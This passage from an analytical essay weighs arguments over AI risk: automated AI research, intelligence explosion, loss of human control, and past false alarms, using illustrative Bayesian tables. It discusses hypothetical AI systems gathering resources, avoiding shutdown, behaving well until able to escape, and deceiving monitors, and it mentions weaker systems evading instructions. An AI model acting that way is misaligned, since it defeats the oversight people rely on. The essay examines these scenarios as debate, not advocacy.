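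If AI did 26 percent of the work instantly, and people took as long as before on the other 74 percent, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). At 90 percent, it would go ten times as fast. So most of the acceleration depends on the tasks that are hardest to automate.

It also depends on whether AI adds researchers fast enough to make up for discoveries getting harder. Suppose AI's capability, measured in some agreed way, takes 12 months to double. If each later doubling takes 20 percent less time than the one before, ten doublings take about four and a half years. If each takes 25 percent longer, they take about 33 years. The paper argues that preliminary evidence favours acceleration, but acknowledges the other possibility. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek news report on the paper, lists the paper's caveats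 that limited hardware, tasks that resist automation and diminishing returns could each stop an intelligence explosion.

Others have made similar objections in more detail. Bareis and colleagues single out the philosopher David Thorstad, who argues that growth in hardware is slowing, that each advance takes more research than the last, and that improvements in AI will eventually meet physical limits. Field (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found the academics more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies. The company researchers may know more, or they may overestimate the technology they work on, much as Blondlot's observers were wrong about N-rays despite knowing more about them than anyone else.

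CFCs are the best historical comparison because other chemists could check each link in Molina and Rowland's chain of reactions. Estimates of the eventual ozone loss rose and fell while the danger remained real, so a few contradictory forecasts of automated research would not show that the claim is wrong. But chemists could send their own instruments into the stratosphere, whereas CSET's *When AI Builds AI* reports that public information about automated research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary company releases. It also finds the existing evidence insufficient for measuring or forecasting such research. Seventeen of Field's 25 interviewees expected companies or governments to increasingly keep their most capable research systems for internal use, which would leave outsiders with even less to examine.

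In that respect the automation claim resembles the case of leaded petrol, whose makers controlled most of the research for 40 years. But Kehoe published reassurance, while Anthropic and OpenAI have published the alarming figures themselves. A company that admits a danger in its own product is usually more believable than one that denies it, though a claim to have automated research may also impress investors. An independent auditor could check the figures.

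Most of the remaining silence therefore comes from a lack of access. Those who trust the mainstream can't say that outside experts have examined the companies' records and found nothing, because outsiders haven't been able to examine them. Price would want somebody to do so, and embedded auditors, which the September paper recommends, would be one way. On the third view, the lack of a refutation from outsiders is very weak evidence until they have access.

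### Controlling something far more capable

Krueger's simple version of the control claim is that people drove many other species to extinction because they were better at getting resources, and a more capable AI might do the same to people. It would not need to hate anyone, because almost any goal gives a system some reason to gather resources and avoid being shut down, an idea researchers call instrumental convergence. Krueger adds that some people might knowingly deploy a system with a 99 percent chance of making them rich and powerful and a 1 percent chance of killing everyone.

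He also points out that no safe experiment can definitively show whether an AI system would kill everyone. A test with a weaker system doesn't show what a stronger one would do, and if a test with a strong system failed, no one would survive to publish the result.

Physicists faced the same difficulty with the fears of an ignited atmosphere and of collider disasters, and they answered both by calculating from well-tested laws. AI Impacts observes that AI researchers have no comparable theory of intelligence, and little data, because nobody has encountered an intelligence more capable than all humans. The lack of a safety report like the collider physicists' therefore partly reflects the state of AI research. It doesn't show that experts are avoiding the question or that the danger is real.

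Recombinant DNA, a case AI Impacts also describes, is a closer comparison in this respect. In the early 1970s the biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a cancer-causing virus into a common gut bacterium, but colleagues who worried that the bacteria might escape persuaded him to stop. Biologists could not calculate the risk. In 1974 a committee under Berg asked for a moratorium on certain experiments, and biologists observed it even though many disagreed. In 1975 a conference at Asilomar, California, let most of the work resume under strict rules, which officials gradually relaxed as the experiments proved safe. Berg said in 2007 that he and his colleagues had overestimated the risks, but that caution was sensible when they had no data.

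The biologists could learn in small steps because a harmless result in a sealed laboratory was evidence about the next experiment. People who accept the control claim doubt that AI works this way. A system with the goal of escaping might behave well until it was strong enough to succeed, which would make its good record misleading.

Several critics have answered the control claim. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, thinks fears of an unstoppable takeover are overblown and sees control of AI by a few companies as the greater danger. Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety specialist at OpenAI, objects that people often discuss extinction without quantifiable evidence, according to *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă*, Mediafax's Romanian summary of a WIRED expert panel. Both give reasons for doubt, but neither identifies an error in the argument.

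Pinker has suggested that people who fear AI wrongly imagine an intelligent tool developing an alpha male's desire to dominate. That is a fair reply to science fiction, but it leaves unanswered his opponents' argument from instrumental convergence, which doesn't require any such desire. Readers complained in comments on the 2022 debate *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* that he showed no familiarity with this argument.

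Narayanan and Kapoor come closer to answering it. They argue that companies won't give an AI system important powers until it has proved reliable in smaller jobs, so a system likely to interpret its instructions disastrously would fail long before it could do much damage. People can also limit what a system has access to, monitor it, and use other software to check its work. Engineers make many dangerous machines tolerably safe this way. The approach is weakest against a system that behaves well in small jobs because it has learned that doing so gets it larger ones. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem that researchers can work on. They may be right, but nobody has shown that the methods will still work on a system that is better at deceiving people than people are at catching it.

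Yudkowsky and Soares have not finished their argument either. They need to show that training will probably produce a system with harmful aims, not only that it could. Comparisons with evolution or with extinct animals suggest that this could happen but don't establish how likely it is.

Of the three views, Polanyi's offers the most reassuring explanation of why AI risk arguments go unanswered. Stent would have excused scientists from answering a claim they could not connect to accepted knowledge. Until recently, that described the claim that humans could lose control of AI, but the connection is easier to make now that laboratories observe weaker systems evading instructions. AI risk is prominent enough for Levy's rule to apply, which holds that a good objection would have been answered by now. But his rule also requires a settled body of experts to trust, and eminent experts disagree about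 AI risk. Price would rightly say that this disagreement is more than enough to justify investigation, but it is little help in estimating how likely the danger is.

### What the silence is worth

The earlier model of silence can be used to put rough numbers on the control claim. Few people would now call the claim ignored, so the relevant evidence is the lack of any confirmation or refutation that most of the field accepts. A reply that persuades only people who already agreed with it gives an outsider little reason to change his view.

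As before, c is the chance that experts would have confirmed the claim by now if it were true, and r is the chance that they would have refuted it by now if it were false. The figures below are invented. In the first row, both chances are low because no test is both safe and decisive. A sceptic might put c higher, arguing that if powerful AI were uncontrollable, failures in weaker systems would already have convinced most experts. Someone more worried might put r higher, arguing that a company that could prove its future systems controllable would have a strong incentive to publish the proof.

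| Assumption | c | r | Ratio | Starting at 1% | Starting at 10% | Starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No decisive test | 0.05 | 0.10 | 1.06 | 1.1% | 10.5% | 51% |
| Sceptic | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.7% | 7% | 40% |
| Worried | 0.05 | 0.50 | 1.90 | 1.9% | 17% | 66% |

The sceptic's and the worried person's figures both look too strong. Weaker systems have already misbehaved and experts still disagree about what that implies, so 0.40 seems a high estimate of how easily failures would convince them. The 0.50 estimate depends on engineers being able to prove something about a machine that nobody has built. The first row is probably nearest the truth, and in that row the lack of an answer hardly changes anything.

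The columns differ much more than the rows. AI Impacts collected estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe, which is a broader claim than the control claim. They range from about 1 percent, given by two self-described optimists, to Yudkowsky's near certainty. Nobody could move from one end of that range to the other by thinking harder about why experts haven't settled the question.

### The record of past alarms

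Since the starting estimate matters so much, people look for it in the record of past alarms. Critics of AI risk often mention overpopulation or another fear that came to nothing. In a post on Astral Codex Ten, his later blog, Alexander rejects the argument that AI will be safe because people once worried about coffee and it turned out to be safe. He points out that people also worried too little about tobacco and leaded petrol. Anyone who uses false panics as a rule of thumb would have to show that they are more common than neglected dangers, and he doubts that anyone has done so or could. A critic who looks for a false alarm will certainly find one, so finding it is almost no evidence that AI is safe.

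Alexander applies the same standard to his own side. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher who worries about extinction, likes to point out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Alexander once found this persuasive, but later saw that it has the same form as the argument about coffee. Rutherford's mistake doesn't show that today's sceptics are wrong. The same objection applies to citing Semmelweis and Wegener in support of AI risk arguments.

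The critics have a stronger argument than the coffee example. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes Pinker's complaint that people who fear AI start from a couple of assumptions and build a chain of abstract reasoning, adding one dubious assumption after another. The economist Tyler Cowen, who posted it, wrote that his own view was not far from Pinker's. Ehrlich's forecast of famine was a chain of this kind, and it failed because he underestimated how much more food plant breeders and farmers could grow. If an argument needs five independent assumptions and each has a 70 percent chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is only about 17 percent. This is a good reason to distrust a long and detailed scenario, but it is less damaging to the bare control claim, which could come true in ways that no scenario describes.

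In *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Safety Arguments*, Malcolm and Simone Collins reply to Alexander by comparing accurate and inaccurate doomsday predictions on features such as whether a warning comes with something people can do about it. This is the right kind of comparison, but it has the same problem that weakened the first collider safety argument. Only survivors can keep a list of extinction predictions, so every prediction on the list will have failed, whether such predictions were usually foolish or sometimes sound. Predictions of mass death short of extinction don't have this problem, and Alexander notes that some of them came true, including predictions of wars and epidemics.

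*Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?* (2018) argued that past mistaken predictions don't justify dismissing all such worries. That is true, but past predictions should count when they come from the same people using the same methods. Seismologists learned more about Browning's earthquake warning by examining his earlier forecasts than they could have from other people's false alarms.

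A similar check on AI forecasts shows that some sceptics were wrong. Alexander quotes Pinker doubting further progress in 2019, 2022 and 2023, each time shortly before models improved a great deal. This is evidence against Pinker's judgment of how capable AI will become, but hardly any evidence against his judgment of whether people can control it.

The other side has also made testable predictions. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander helped write in 2025, gave 2027 as the most likely year for its main breakthrough, though its authors' median estimates were somewhat later. In one of its endings, AI kills nearly everyone in mid-2030. Suppose a reader gives the authors a 10 percent chance of being right about how fast AI improves, and that if they are right, the breakthrough would have a 30 percent chance of coming by the end of 2027. If it doesn't come by then, the reader should lower the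 10 percent to about 7. If their being right would also mean a 90 percent chance by 2035, and the breakthrough hasn't come by then, the figure should be about 1 percent.
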